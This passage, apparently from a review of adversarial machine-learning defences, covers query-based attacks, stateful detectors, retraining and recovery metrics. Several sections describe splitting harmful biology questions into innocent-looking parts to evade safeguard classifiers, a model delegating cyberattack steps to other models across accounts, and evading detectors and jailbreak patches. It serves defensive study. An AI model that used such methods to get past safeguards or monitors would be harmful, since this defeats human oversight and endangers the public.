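Many attackers of image classifiers submit thousands of slightly altered versions of one picture, checking whether the answer changes. The defence of Chen and colleagues stores each account's queries to detect this. A neural network converts each image into 256 numbers so that a rotated or brightened copy stays close to the original. The defence then compares every new image with the 50 most similar stored ones and raises an alarm if the average distance is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images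 would cause an alarm if somebody submitted them all in random order.

If the provider closes an account at the first alarm, the number of alarms during an attack is also the number of accounts the attacker loses. Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one caused 288 alarms in about 14,700 queries and the other 6,377 alarms in about 325,000. Both rates are about one alarm every 51 queries. The defence can't raise alarms any sooner because it needs 50 earlier images for the comparison.

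Attackers who disguised the similarity between their queries did better, but the most successful of these attacks still caused 97 alarms per success and failed about a quarter of the time. An attacker with a single account could avoid alarms altogether only by waiting for old queries to drop out of the store. If the provider keeps queries for 100 hours, Chen and colleagues estimate that one successful attack would take more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push old ones out with unrelated images, which at Google's prices would have raised the cost of an attack from about $20 to about $1,500. Storing the queries would cost the provider less than a tenth of a cent per user each month.

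The false alarm rate is the weakest part of this result. Real people don't submit images in random order, and somebody who uploads 60 holiday photographs of the same beach may look like an attacker. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice, but using a stricter definition of similarity to lower it also lets more attacks through. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate that such defences can reach at a given false alarm rate.

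A record of queries also contains no trace of an attack prepared offline on a substitute model, and it doesn't stop an attacker who would accept any misclassified image. The classifier in the experiment was 92% accurate, so an attacker who submitted random images would find an error after about 13 attempts.

### Counting flagged queries

Stateful detection adds a second system to the classifier, but the classifier's own answers already contain evidence of probing. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call a query flagged if the classifier assigns it to the class the attacker wants to avoid, whether or not that answer is correct. A harmless email to a friend costs a spammer almost nothing to send. A message that the filter recognises as spam may lead the provider to slow down or close the account. They therefore propose to measure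 an attack by

cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total and Q_flagged are the numbers of all queries and of flagged ones, c_0 is the basic cost of a query, and c_flagged is the much larger cost of being flagged.

In five published attacks on an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. One of the attacks needed 1,752 queries, of which 953 were flagged. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, the fees come to $2.63. If the provider closes an account after every tenth flagged query and a new account costs 50 cents, the attacker also spends about $48 on accounts. If it closes the account after every flagged query, the attacker spends about $477 on them. The provider's policy on closing accounts can therefore affect the cost of an attack much more than its query fees do.

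By the same count, the probes in the "Security Theater" experiment were more conspicuous against the spam filter than against the CAPTCHA classifier. The spam filter accepted only half of the attacker's 1,000 probes, so about 500 would have been flagged, compared with about 80 for the CAPTCHA classifier, which accepted 92%.

Attackers who know that flagged queries cost more can make fewer of them by making more unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues changed one attack so that it made less than half as many flagged queries but two to three times as many unflagged ones. For another attack, cutting flagged queries by a third or slightly more took at least 350 times as many unflagged ones, which would be worthwhile only if being flagged cost roughly 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query. Since c_0 and c_flagged differ between services, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that researchers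 report both counts and let readers apply their own values for these costs.

### Misuse spread over many requests

People who misuse a chatbot can divide a harmful task into questions that each look innocent, so a safeguard classifier that reads one question at a time may not flag any of them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote 50 difficult biology questions that well-guarded models normally refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weaker model broke each question into harmless-looking parts and combined the answers, the share answered correctly rose to 50.6%.

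The parts were also hard to detect. Brown and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier from Meta, reached 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the divided questions. After further training on examples of these attacks, it reached 0.89 on the jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on the divided questions.

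The researchers then tried to classify users instead of prompts. Their defence keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, and a language model reads them together to decide whether the user is harmful. A user can evade a defence that reads only the latest prompts by following harmful requests with enough innocent ones. Keeping the most suspicious prompts, however old, makes this harder. The AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users when the larger of two language models was the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one.

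A detector with an AUC of 0.86 can still raise many false alarms. The next table shows precision with the threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

| Share of a harmful user's prompts that are harmful | Precision, single prompts | Precision, stored prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | less than 0.1% | 17.4% |

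Storing prompts has the advantage of keeping precision roughly constant as the attacker adds innocent requests. But more than four in five alarms are false in every row, so a provider could hardly block users on this evidence alone. Brown and colleagues also list false positive rates of 81% to 87% for the stored prompts. Each of these figures equals one minus the precision, so they appear to be the share of alarms that are false rather than the share of innocent users who trigger an alarm.

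The defence assumes that the harmful parts look at least slightly more suspicious than the rest. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, object that nobody can know in advance which innocent-looking piece will matter. A login page, for example, is harmless until the same user also has a deceptive email and the code to send it. Their system therefore records what a user has obtained, regardless of what the user claims to want. Experts list capabilities, such as a form that captures passwords, and sort them by the kind of attack they serve. The system adds the capabilities each session produced to a permanent inventory for that user, and raises an alarm once the inventory contains a set fraction of what some attack requires.

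Isak and Dressman first showed that the attack can succeed, in 1,080 runs on nine models and two harmful tasks. The average success rate was 18.7% when the attacker sent all the parts in one message, 26% over several messages in one conversation, and 37.4% in separate sessions.

Because the inventory never shrinks, innocent sessions can't dilute it, and repeated requests add nothing. The same property could cause trouble with honest users, since a web developer who spends a year building login pages and email tools may collect much of what a phishing attack needs. The system also detects only attacks on the experts' list and assumes that the attacker uses only one account.

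### Misuse spread over many accounts

Real attackers sometimes use several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, presents both an attack that uses many accounts and a monitor to catch it. In the attack, one language model plans a cyberattack and gives the steps to other models as ordinary engineering jobs. A planner that solved none of the hard test tasks by itself solved 37% to 40% of them this way. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

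The new monitor starts with the same kind of check and gives each request a suspicion score. It then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and adds it to the most similar group of earlier requests, whichever accounts they came from. If no group is similar enough, the request starts a new one. When the highest suspicion scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic, because it compares each request with a summary of each group, which is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation, and only a few requests need the slow final step.

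Brown and colleagues measure time to detect, which is the number of turns the attacker completes before the monitor blocks a harmful one. In tests with 50 attacks hidden among harmless conversations, the new monitor caught attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one. If the standard monitor stopped an attack after 20 turns, the new one would stop it after about 14.

An average time to detect does not distinguish missed attacks from slow detection, because the researchers count a missed attack's full length as its detection time. A monitor that immediately stops half of all 20-turn attacks and misses the rest averages 10 turns, the same as one that stops every attack after 10 turns. The share of attacks caught, which they also report, is therefore as important as the delay.

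The tests had at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, far fewer than a large service would have. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage over the standard monitor persists but shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, presumably because more harmless requests end up in the same groups as the attacker's.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

A detector sorts inputs or users into suspicious and ordinary ones, so it is also a classifier that an attacker can study and evade. Miller and colleagues note that researchers often test detection against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. The results may not hold once the detector's design is public. The confident attacker of Sethi and colleagues got past the margin check without using any more probes than the ordinary attack required.

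Evading a detector is usually harder than that. The attacker needs an input that passes the classifier, avoids the detector and still serves its purpose. The attacker also sees the classifier's answer to every probe but may not see the detector's. Chen and colleagues keep the network that measures similarity secret, so an attacker learns about it only when the provider closes an account. They calculate that each closure reveals about 5.6 bits of information and expect an attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn enough. The provider can reveal even less by waiting before it closes an account. One schedule they consider reduces the information to at most 4.4 bits, but the delay could also halve the number of accounts needed for a direct attack.

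The protection this gives depends on the price of an account. If accounts cost 10 cents, losing 97 of them costs the attacker less than $10. If each one needs a verified bank card, the same attack may be impractical. For this reason, Brown and colleagues suggested in 2025 that providers could make disposable identities harder to obtain. They also noted that switching between many new accounts may itself look unusual.

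A fair test of a detector gives the attacker full knowledge of it and measures how much time or money the detector adds to a successful attack, at a false alarm rate the defender can tolerate. For their 2026 monitor, Brown and colleagues let red-teamers inspect the whole system for two months and used the findings to improve it. The exercise also showed that attackers are less careful than they could be. The red-teamers kept reusing variations of the same attack on different accounts, so the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks that it was not designed for.

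## Recoverability: whether and how fast the classifier can be repaired

Recoverability covers whether the defender can get the classifier working again after detecting an attack, how long this takes, and what resources and side effects it involves. Suppose a spammer gets past a filter by misspelling the word "pills". Retraining on a few hundred labelled copies of the message will probably stop the campaign by the next morning. If the spammer instead sends ordinary-looking messages from stolen accounts, a filter that uses only the wording and the sender may never learn to stop them, however many labels the defender pays for. A fast repair can also do too much harm, for example if the retrained filter rejects a tenth of all legitimate mail.

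### When retraining cannot help

Sethi and colleagues use a classifier with two yes-or-no features to explain the limits of retraining. To make their example concrete, suppose the first feature is 1 if the recipient knows the sender's address, and the second is 1 if the wording is typical of personal mail. The legitimate training example is (1,1) and the malicious one is (0,0). The defender's classifier accepts a message if either feature is 1, so that a friend can write from a new address.

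Three kinds of message pass this classifier, and an attacker could use any of them.

| Attack input | Example | Rule that stops it and still accepts (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | A sales pitch from a stolen account | Accept only if the wording is typical |
| (0,1) | A chatty message from an unknown address | Accept only if the recipient knows the address |
| (1,1) | A chatty message from a stolen account | None |

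A classifier gives the same answer to any two inputs with the same features. If an attack and legitimate mail both have the features (1,1), the defender can only accept both or reject both, and retraining can't change that. This is data nullification, an idea Sethi and Kantardzic credit to a 2013 paper by Kantchelian and others. To recover, the defender needs a new feature that differs between the two, such as where the links in a message lead.

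An attacker who chooses at random among the three inputs picks (1,1) a third of the time, so Sethi and colleagues say the defender can recover in two cases out of three. But those odds apply only to the first round. If the spammer sends (1,0) and the defender switches to accepting only typical wording, the spammer can then send (0,1), which passes the new rule. Once the defender has labelled examples of both attacks, the only rule that fits all the data accepts (1,1) alone. Any later attack that works must be a nullification attack.

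Such close imitation also limits what the attacker can send. A short request for money, sent from a friend's stolen account, could still work, but a long advertisement for pills probably couldn't.

With realistic features, attacks and legitimate mail usually overlap only partially. Suppose 60% of attack messages fall in a region of the feature space that also contains 10% of legitimate mail. The defender can block the region and lose that legitimate mail, or leave it open and let those attacks through. Whether the classifier is repairable depends on how much legitimate mail the defender is willing to lose. A useful report gives recall after the repair at a fixed false positive rate.

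### Data leakage

Sethi and colleagues measure the overlap with a quantity they call data leakage. They train a one-class classifier, which sees only legitimate examples and draws a tight boundary around them, and then calculate

Data leakage = attack inputs inside the boundary / attack inputs

Their setting allows up to about a tenth of the legitimate training examples to fall outside the boundary. If data leakage is 0.67, two thirds of the attacks lie in a region that holds roughly nine tenths of the legitimate inputs. Blocking that region would stop those attacks but would also block nearly all legitimate inputs.

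On two synthetic datasets and the CAPTCHA data, leakage was between 0 and 0.1 when the defender used an ordinary two-class classifier. With a restrictive classifier, which accepts only inputs close to the legitimate training data, leakage was between 0.23 and 0.67.

Sethi and colleagues call the measure ad hoc, and it has weaknesses. They don't specify whether its denominator includes attack inputs that the defender's classifier rejected. It probably doesn't, because in one test the classifier accepted only 4% of the attack inputs and leakage was still 0.67. They also couldn't train an accurate one-class classifier on data with many features, so they used adversarial margin density for their other datasets.

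A more basic problem is that attack inputs inside the boundary may still be separable from legitimate ones. They might cluster in a part of the region where little legitimate mail falls, and a classifier retrained on labelled attacks could exclude that part. High leakage suggests that repair may fail, but retraining the classifier and measuring the result tests this directly.

### How long recovery takes

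Recovery time is hard to measure on real data streams because nobody knows exactly when the data changed or how well a classifier could perform afterwards. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2015), in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, solve both problems by constructing the change themselves from two stable streams, A and B. In one of their examples, A contains quality ratings of red wine and B contains quality ratings of white wine. In a spam version, both streams would contain legitimate mail, with last year's spam in A and new spam in B.

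A third stream, C, gradually changes from A to B. At time t, the next item comes from A with probability

λ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(4(t − t_0)/w))

and otherwise from B, where t_0 is the midpoint of the change and w controls how long it lasts. The researchers run the same learning algorithm on all three streams and compare its performance. If S_A(t), S_B(t) and S_C(t) are the performance curves, then

Recovery duration = (t_2 − t_1) / T

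where t_1 is the time at which S_C drops below 95% of S_A, t_2 is the time at which it climbs back to 95% of S_B, and T is the length of the stream. The depth of the fall is

Maximum performance loss = largest value of [S(t) − S_C(t)] / S(t)

where S(t) is the lower of S_A(t) and S_B(t).

Suppose a stream has 20,000 emails, and a filter settles at 96% accuracy on A and 90% on B. On the mixed stream, its accuracy drops below 91.2% at email 10,200, falls to a low of 60%, and returns to 85.5% at email 11,400. Recovery duration is 1,200 / 20,000 = 0.06, and maximum performance loss is (90 − 60) / 90, or 33%. In a stream twice as long, the same recovery would have a duration of 0.03, so it is clearer to report the 1,200 emails or the hours they took to arrive.

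For security, the choice of baseline causes a bigger problem. If half of the incoming mail is malicious and the new attacks have exactly the same features as legitimate messages, no classifier can do better than 50% on stream B, and the threshold for recovery is 47.5%. A filter that accepts everything has an accuracy of 50%, so by this definition it counts as recovered as soon as it fails, and its maximum performance loss is about zero. A classifier would therefore get a perfect score on both measures under an attack that makes repair impossible. The measures show how quickly a classifier approaches the best it could do, so the defender also has to report S_B to check that this best is good enough.

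### The Predict-Detect system

Shaker and Hüllermeier fix stream B in advance, whereas attackers adapt to the deployed classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic's Predict-Detect system is meant to influence that adaptation so that repair stays possible. It divides the features between a visible model, which classifies the traffic, and a hidden model, which classifies the same inputs. Outsiders never see the hidden model's outputs, so an attacker can't learn about it by probing. An attack designed to pass the visible model will often fail to fool the hidden one, and the two will disagree.

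The design works only if each set of features is enough on its own to classify inputs well. Sethi and Kantardzic rank the features by how well each separates the two classes, then assign them alternately to the two models. On five cybersecurity datasets, the weaker of the two models was between 0.1 and 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single model with all the features.

The system keeps a running average of how often the models disagree. If D is 1 when they disagree about an input and 0 when they agree, each input changes the average A to

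A_new = (1 − 1/N) × A_old + D/N

where N is the window, which determines how quickly older inputs lose influence. An alarm sounds when A differs from its normal level by more than a set number of standard deviations, usually three. The system estimates the normal level and the standard deviation from the training data. After an alarm, people label the next N inputs. If the labels confirm that accuracy has fallen significantly, the system uses them to retrain both models.

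Suppose that N is 500, the models normally disagree on 2% of inputs, and the alarm sounds at 5%. An attack then raises disagreement to 32% of traffic. After n inputs, the running average is expected to be

32% − 30% × (499/500)^n

which reaches 5% when (499/500)^n = 0.9, or after about 53 inputs. The defender then collects 500 inputs to label, so retraining can't begin until about 553 inputs after the attack starts. Most of this delay comes from collecting the inputs.

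The alarm may never go off if attacks are a small part of the traffic. If half the inputs in the example are malicious, overall disagreement of 32% means that the models disagree about 62% of the malicious inputs. If only 1% of the traffic were malicious, overall disagreement would be 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 62% = 2.6%. Even if the models disagreed about every malicious input, it would be only 2.98%, and only an unusual run of disagreements would push the average to the alarm threshold of 5%. If they disagree about 62% of malicious inputs, overall disagreement reaches 5% only when attacks make up 5% of traffic. On a service that handles a million inputs a day, that is 50,000 attacks a day, although chance fluctuations could set off the alarm at a somewhat lower number.

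Sethi and Kantardzic did test rarer attacks, down to 5% of traffic, with the threshold lowered to 1.5 standard deviations. In the example, this would put the alarm at 3.5%, still too high to detect an attack that forms 1% of traffic.

Labels are also less useful when attacks are rare, because most randomly chosen inputs are legitimate. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore reserve up to half of the labels for inputs on which the two models disagree. In a synthetic stream with 5% attacks and a budget of 25 labels per alarm, about twelve of the labelled inputs (48%) were malicious with their method, compared with about one (4%) with random selection. The F1 score over the whole stream was 0.84 with their method and 0.66 with random selection.

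### Results against simulated attackers

The main experiments used streams in which half the inputs were malicious. They used the confident attacker from the detectability experiments, who discards accepted probes that look uncertain. In the single-attack test, the stream had 20,000 inputs, with probing starting after 1,000 and the attack after 10,000.

Sethi and Kantardzic compared two versions of Predict-Detect. After a repair, one keeps the same division of features, and the other ranks and divides them again. The baselines were a classifier that is never repaired; MD3, the researchers' earlier detector, which checks for a rise in inputs on which the members of an ensemble disagree; and a monitor that immediately receives the correct label for every input. The table shows accuracy over the whole stream, with the share of inputs that needed labels in brackets.

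| Dataset | No repair (0%) | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same division | Predict-Detect, new division | All inputs labelled (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2% | 74.2% (0%) | 85.4% (5%) | 93.7% (2.5%) | 95.7% |
| CAPTCHA | 74.3% | 73.9% (0%) | 97.4% (2.5%) | 96.5% (2.5%) | 97.7% |
| Phishing web pages | 68.9% | 68.5% (0%) | 90.1% (4.2%) | 91.3% (2.5%) | 93.8% |
| Handwritten 0 and 8 | 71.9% | 71.7% (0%) | 91.8% (2.5%) | 92.9% (2.5%) | 95.6% |

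MD3 missed the attack on every dataset because the attacker avoided the region where the ensemble's classifiers disagree. Both versions of Predict-Detect caught it every time. In most cases they needed 500 labels, the number required for a single alarm.

The averages understate the severity of a breach because they include the 10,000 inputs before the attack. The unrepaired classifier's accuracy of about 74% is roughly what a nearly perfect classifier would average if it accepted every attack in the second half. A total breach lasting 553 inputs would lower the average by only 1.4 percentage points.

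A second test repeated the attack five times on a stream of 100,000 inputs, with a window of 1,000. After each repair, the attacker probed the new model and attacked again.

| Dataset | No repair (0%) | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same division | Predict-Detect, new division | All inputs labelled (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 55.1% | 54.9% (0%) | 87.7% (5%) | 90.5% (5%) | 94.8% |
| CAPTCHA | 54.8% | 54.9% (0%) | 96.5% (6%) | 96.8% (5%) | 97.6% |
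| Phishing web pages | 50.7% | 62.4% (2%) | 93.1% (6%) | 94.7% (5%) | 95.7% |
| Handwritten 0 and 8 | 52.9% | 73.0% (2%) | 91.5% (7%) | 93.5% (5%) | 95.0% |

Each alarm used labels for 1% of the stream, so five attacks required labels for at least 5%. The version that kept the same division raised one or two extra alarms on three of the datasets. On average, it was 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the fully labelled monitor, while the version that made a new division was 1.9 points less accurate.

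A new division moves some of the secret features into the visible model, so an attacker who remembers earlier rounds could gradually learn about all the features and then imitate legitimate inputs completely. Sethi and Kantardzic knew of no documented attack of this kind, but they recommend keeping the same division for as long as it works.

The simulation doesn't include an attacker who combines knowledge from several rounds. It also starts each new attack 10,000 inputs after the previous one began, which always leaves the defender enough time to finish the repair. A real spammer might return within the hour or run two campaigns at once.

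The hidden model also protects its features only against probing. A spammer who has legitimate emails can copy them whole, including features the spammer doesn't know are important. If the hidden model relies on the sender's reputation, for example, the spammer can send from a stolen account. Sethi and Kantardzic say their design makes data nullification impossible for an attacker with incomplete information, but it would be safer to say the design makes it harder.

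The accuracy figures also combine accepted attacks with wrongly blocked legitimate inputs, although the two errors would affect the service's users very differently. With equal numbers of legitimate and malicious inputs, 94% accuracy could mean that the classifier blocks 12% of legitimate inputs, accepts 12% of attacks, or makes some of both errors.

The experiments also don't show how much the alarm adds, because they don't include a classifier that retrains on a schedule. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) compared drift detectors with other ways of adapting to change and found that traditional batch learning often did better. It also argues that drift detection is ill-posed, since in practice nobody can verify when a change has happened.

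The start of a simulated attack is known, so a rough comparison is possible. The 5,000 labels that Predict-Detect used for five attacks would also have been enough to retrain on a schedule, every 20,000 inputs with 1,000 labels each time. If an attack started at a random moment, the next scheduled retraining would come 10,000 inputs later on average, whereas the alarm should sound after about a hundred if disagreement rises as sharply as in the earlier example. The alarm is therefore much faster against large attacks, but scheduled retraining happens even when an attack is too small to set off the alarm, so a defender may want both.

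### Patching safeguard classifiers

A company that runs a chatbot can repair its safeguard classifier by training it on jailbreaks that have already worked. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this requires. They used six kinds of jailbreak, such as writing a request in code or steering a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic. For each kind, they took a few successful examples and had a language model write variations aimed at other forbidden requests, making 1,000 attempts per kind. They used the results to improve the defences of three chatbots in five ways.

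The most effective method was to further train the guard, a small language model that screens users' inputs. After the defender saw one example of each kind of jailbreak, the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6% on average. The success rate of modified versions that the defender had not seen, such as a message in Morse code instead of a simpler cipher, fell by 93.6%.

How well a patch generalised depended on the method. Filters that search for patterns in the text also reduced the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the modified versions. Training the guard on the artificial variations as well as the original examples reduced the average success rate over familiar and modified attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 8 attempts at the higher rate and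 77 at the lower one.

All five methods made the chatbots refuse more harmless requests, though Peng and colleagues consider the increase acceptable. Training the guard further increased these refusals the least. But the harmless requests in the test came from the same public collection of conversations as those in the training data. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may have partly adapted to that collection, so the patch could block more harmless requests from people who write differently.

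Peng and colleagues prepared the modified jailbreaks in advance instead of letting an attacker probe the repaired guard, so their study doesn't show whether the patch would survive a renewed attack. They warn that attackers who know how the repair works might design attacks to evade it. They measure speed by the number of examples, not by time, so the results don't show how many hours a company would need to discover a jailbreak, test a patch and release it.

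The chatbots in that study are now old, and the more recent evidence is indirect. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks and used them successfully against Grok 4.5, which suggests that blocking a particular prompt may do little against variations of it. However, it isn't clear from their test which of the techniques the company had tried to patch.

Anthropic made a more fundamental repair when it switched to an exchange classifier. Testers then needed about twice as many attempts to find each high-risk vulnerability, but they still found some. These counts measure resistance before and after a repair, but a defender also needs to know how long attackers can use a new jailbreak before it is patched.

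### Late labels and lasting harm

The Predict-Detect experiments assume that correct labels are available as soon as the defender asks for them. For some kinds of attack, labelling takes far longer than the rest of the repair. Malware researchers often take their labels from antivirus programs, which may change how they classify a file as more information about it becomes available. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) reports that these labels may not settle until 20 or 30 days after a new threat appears.

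Suppose a malware detector checks 10,000 files a day. The 553 inputs in the earlier example would arrive in about 80 minutes, but reliable labels could take another three or four weeks, so a faster alarm would hardly shorten the recovery. The defender could retrain immediately on provisional labels, but some of those labels would probably mark new malware as legitimate, and the classifier would learn to accept it.

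Slow labels are especially harmful when attacks change quickly, because attackers may have switched to a new version by the time the defender has reliable labels for the old one. Ceschin and colleagues cite a figure that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Attackers can also write messages to mislead the retraining, as in the earlier example of the harmless watch email. Sethi and Kantardzic leave both this and attempts to influence the labelling to future work.

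Even a perfect repair doesn't undo the harm that attackers did before it. Facebook could return stolen accounts to their owners, but the thieves might already have read the private messages in them. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid repair most suitable when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do serious damage. If a single answer could cause great harm, they think relying on rapid repair alone may be inadequate. If people first try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the chatbot repeat a swear word, the company may notice and patch it before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

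## How classifier designs trade one measure against another

To make a classifier hard to evade, a defender might have it accept only inputs that closely resemble known legitimate ones. Sethi and colleagues argue that any attack that gets past such a classifier must also resemble legitimate inputs, so the defender will find it hard to notice and retrain against. A looser classifier lets in more attacks, but most of them will differ from legitimate inputs in some way that the defender can use later. If they are right, a design can increase attack delay while reducing detectability and recoverability.

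### The toy model

Sethi and colleagues illustrate the argument by extending their two-feature example to N yes-or-no features. The legitimate training example has the value 1 for every feature, and the malicious one has 0. Each feature alone separates the two examples, so many rules fit the data equally well. The attacker submits random combinations of values and learns only whether the classifier accepts them.

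For each rule, the evasion probability is the chance that the classifier accepts a random input, and the attacker's certainty is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted input is identical to the legitimate example. With five features there are 32 possible inputs.

| The classifier accepts an input if | Inputs accepted | Evasion probability | Attacker's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| one particular feature is 1 | 16 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
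| all five features are 1 | 1 | 1/32 | 1 |
| at least one feature is 1 | 31 | 31/32 | 1/31 |
| most features are 1 | 16 | 1/2 | 1/16 |

The all-features rule is the hardest to evade, but an attack that passes it is always identical to the legitimate example, a problem called data nullification that retraining can't fix. The any-feature rule reveals the least to attackers, but nearly every input passes it. Sethi and colleagues consider both extremes undesirable, though they say the any-feature rule may suit a defender who faces many unrelated attackers.

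In every row, the two probabilities multiply to 1/32. If a rule accepts k of the 2^N possible inputs, including the legitimate example, then

Evasion probability × attacker's certainty = (k / 2^N) × (1 / k) = 1 / 2^N

whatever k is. Halving the chance of evasion therefore always doubles the attacker's certainty. This trade-off follows from the assumptions of the model, so the table is not evidence that real classifiers behave this way.

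Sethi and colleagues give the majority vote's evasion probability as 1/2 for even N, but this value is correct only for odd N. With four features, a majority means at least three, and only 5 of the 16 inputs have that many. The evasion probability is then 5/16 and the certainty is 1/5, so their product is still 1/16.

All four rules let in the same number of perfect imitations, although the table makes the all-features rule look dangerous. If an attacker sends 32,000 random inputs, about 1,000 will be identical to the legitimate example, and every rule accepts those. The all-features rule stops everything else, while the any-feature rule also lets in about 30,000 cruder attacks. The all-features rule is therefore clearly better against an attacker who just keeps sending random inputs.

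The all-features rule can be worse than the any-feature rule only if attackers search until something works and then reuse it, as real attackers tend to do. Against the all-features rule, the search takes 32 probes on average and always ends in a perfect imitation. Against the any-feature rule, it takes about one probe and ends in a perfect imitation only once in 31 times. The defender must therefore weigh about 31 extra probes against a breach that retraining can't repair. With five features, the extra probes add very little protection. With 30, an attacker would need about a billion random probes to get past the all-features rule, which might well make it the better choice.

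The model also assumes that the attacker learns nothing about individual features, but a more careful attacker could change one feature at a time. Doing this against the majority vote would reveal that every feature counts in the same direction, so the input with five 1s must be the safest choice. Under the one-feature rule, the other four features don't affect the answer, so probing can't reveal which values legitimate inputs have for those features. The two rules have the same figures in the table, but only the one-feature rule keeps the attacker's certainty at 1/16.

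Many attackers also can't use any input that passes. Suppose a spammer has to start from the malicious example and wants to change as few features as possible. The one-feature and any-feature rules require one change, which leaves four unchanged features that the defender can use for repair. The majority vote requires three changes and leaves two features, and the all-features rule requires five and leaves none. The trade-off still holds, because the changed and unchanged features always add up to five, but the majority vote is now clearly harder to evade than the one-feature rule.

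### One-class and two-class classifiers

Sethi and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier to test the argument on data. The one-class classifier draws a tight boundary around the legitimate examples, so it resembles the all-features rule. The two-class classifier learns from both classes and accepts a larger region. The attacker used the ordinary Anchor Points method.

The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, gives the share of all attack inputs that pass the classifier and fall outside the margin. It is the effective attack rate multiplied by one minus the margin density.

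| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Effective attack rate | Data leakage | Margin density | Attacks that pass outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 features | One-class | 97.4% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.56 |
| | Two-class | 100% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | One-class | 97.6% | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.04 |
| | Two-class | 100% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
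| CAPTCHA (people or bots) | One-class | 96.4% | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.88 |
| | Two-class | 100% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

The one-class classifier had a lower attack rate on all three datasets, by 0.46 on average. But its margin density was always zero and its data leakage was always higher. Sethi and colleagues conclude that it "leaves the defender helpless once an attack starts".

The combined figures don't support such a general conclusion. On the two-feature data, the one-class design let about four times as many attacks past both the classifier and the margin as the two-class design did. On the ten-feature data, the two-class design let through about 18 times as many as the one-class design. The two were almost level on the CAPTCHA data. The number of features alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the one-class classifier still accepted 88% of the attacks on the CAPTCHA data,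 which have 26 features.

The same problem affects data leakage. The published figures probably cover only accepted inputs. If so, multiplying them by the attack rate gives the share of all attacks that both pass and closely imitate legitimate data. On the ten-feature data, that share is about 3% for the one-class classifier and 10% for the two-class one. The one-class classifier is worse on the other two datasets, with 38% compared to 0% on one and 20% compared to 1% on the other.

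The two-class classifier's best result, a margin density of 0.85, is probably due in part to how Sethi and colleagues measure margin density. Each model in the ensemble uses half the features, so when there are only two features, each model uses one. An attack that imitates only one feature then splits the ensemble roughly evenly and falls in the margin. With more features, each model uses several, and the split is less even.

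The attacker in this comparison also did not try to avoid the margin. Against a two-class ensemble, the confident attacker got nearly all attacks on the ten-feature and CAPTCHA data past both the classifier and the margin. Against this attacker, a defender who chose the looser design because its attacks are easier to detect would lose that advantage and gain no attack delay.

### Withholding half the features

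The confident attacker succeeded because the ensemble's answers depended on all the features, so probing could reveal how each one affected them. Using many features also hadn't made the classifier harder to evade. Sethi and colleagues compared an ensemble of 50 linear models with a single linear model that favours a few features, and the effective attack rates differed by only 0.01 on average across five datasets. This matches the toy model, in which the one-feature rule and the majority vote are equally likely to be evaded. The result applies to attackers who can use any input that passes. However, the eight spam filters that Biggio and colleagues tested with real spam did differ under attack.

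If extra features add so little resistance, the defender may do better by holding some back. Sethi and colleagues removed a random half of the features before training the classifier, then tested it against the confident attacker. Outsiders still submit complete inputs, so they cannot tell from the exchange that the classifier ignores half of each one. The final column shows how a second model, trained only on the withheld features, responded to the same attacks.

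| Dataset | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, half withheld | Margin density, all features | Margin density, half withheld | Attack rate on the withheld features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| CAPTCHA (people or bots) | 100% | 100% | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Phishing web pages | 93.1% | 89.4% | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Handwritten 0 and 8 | 97.1% | 95.1% | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
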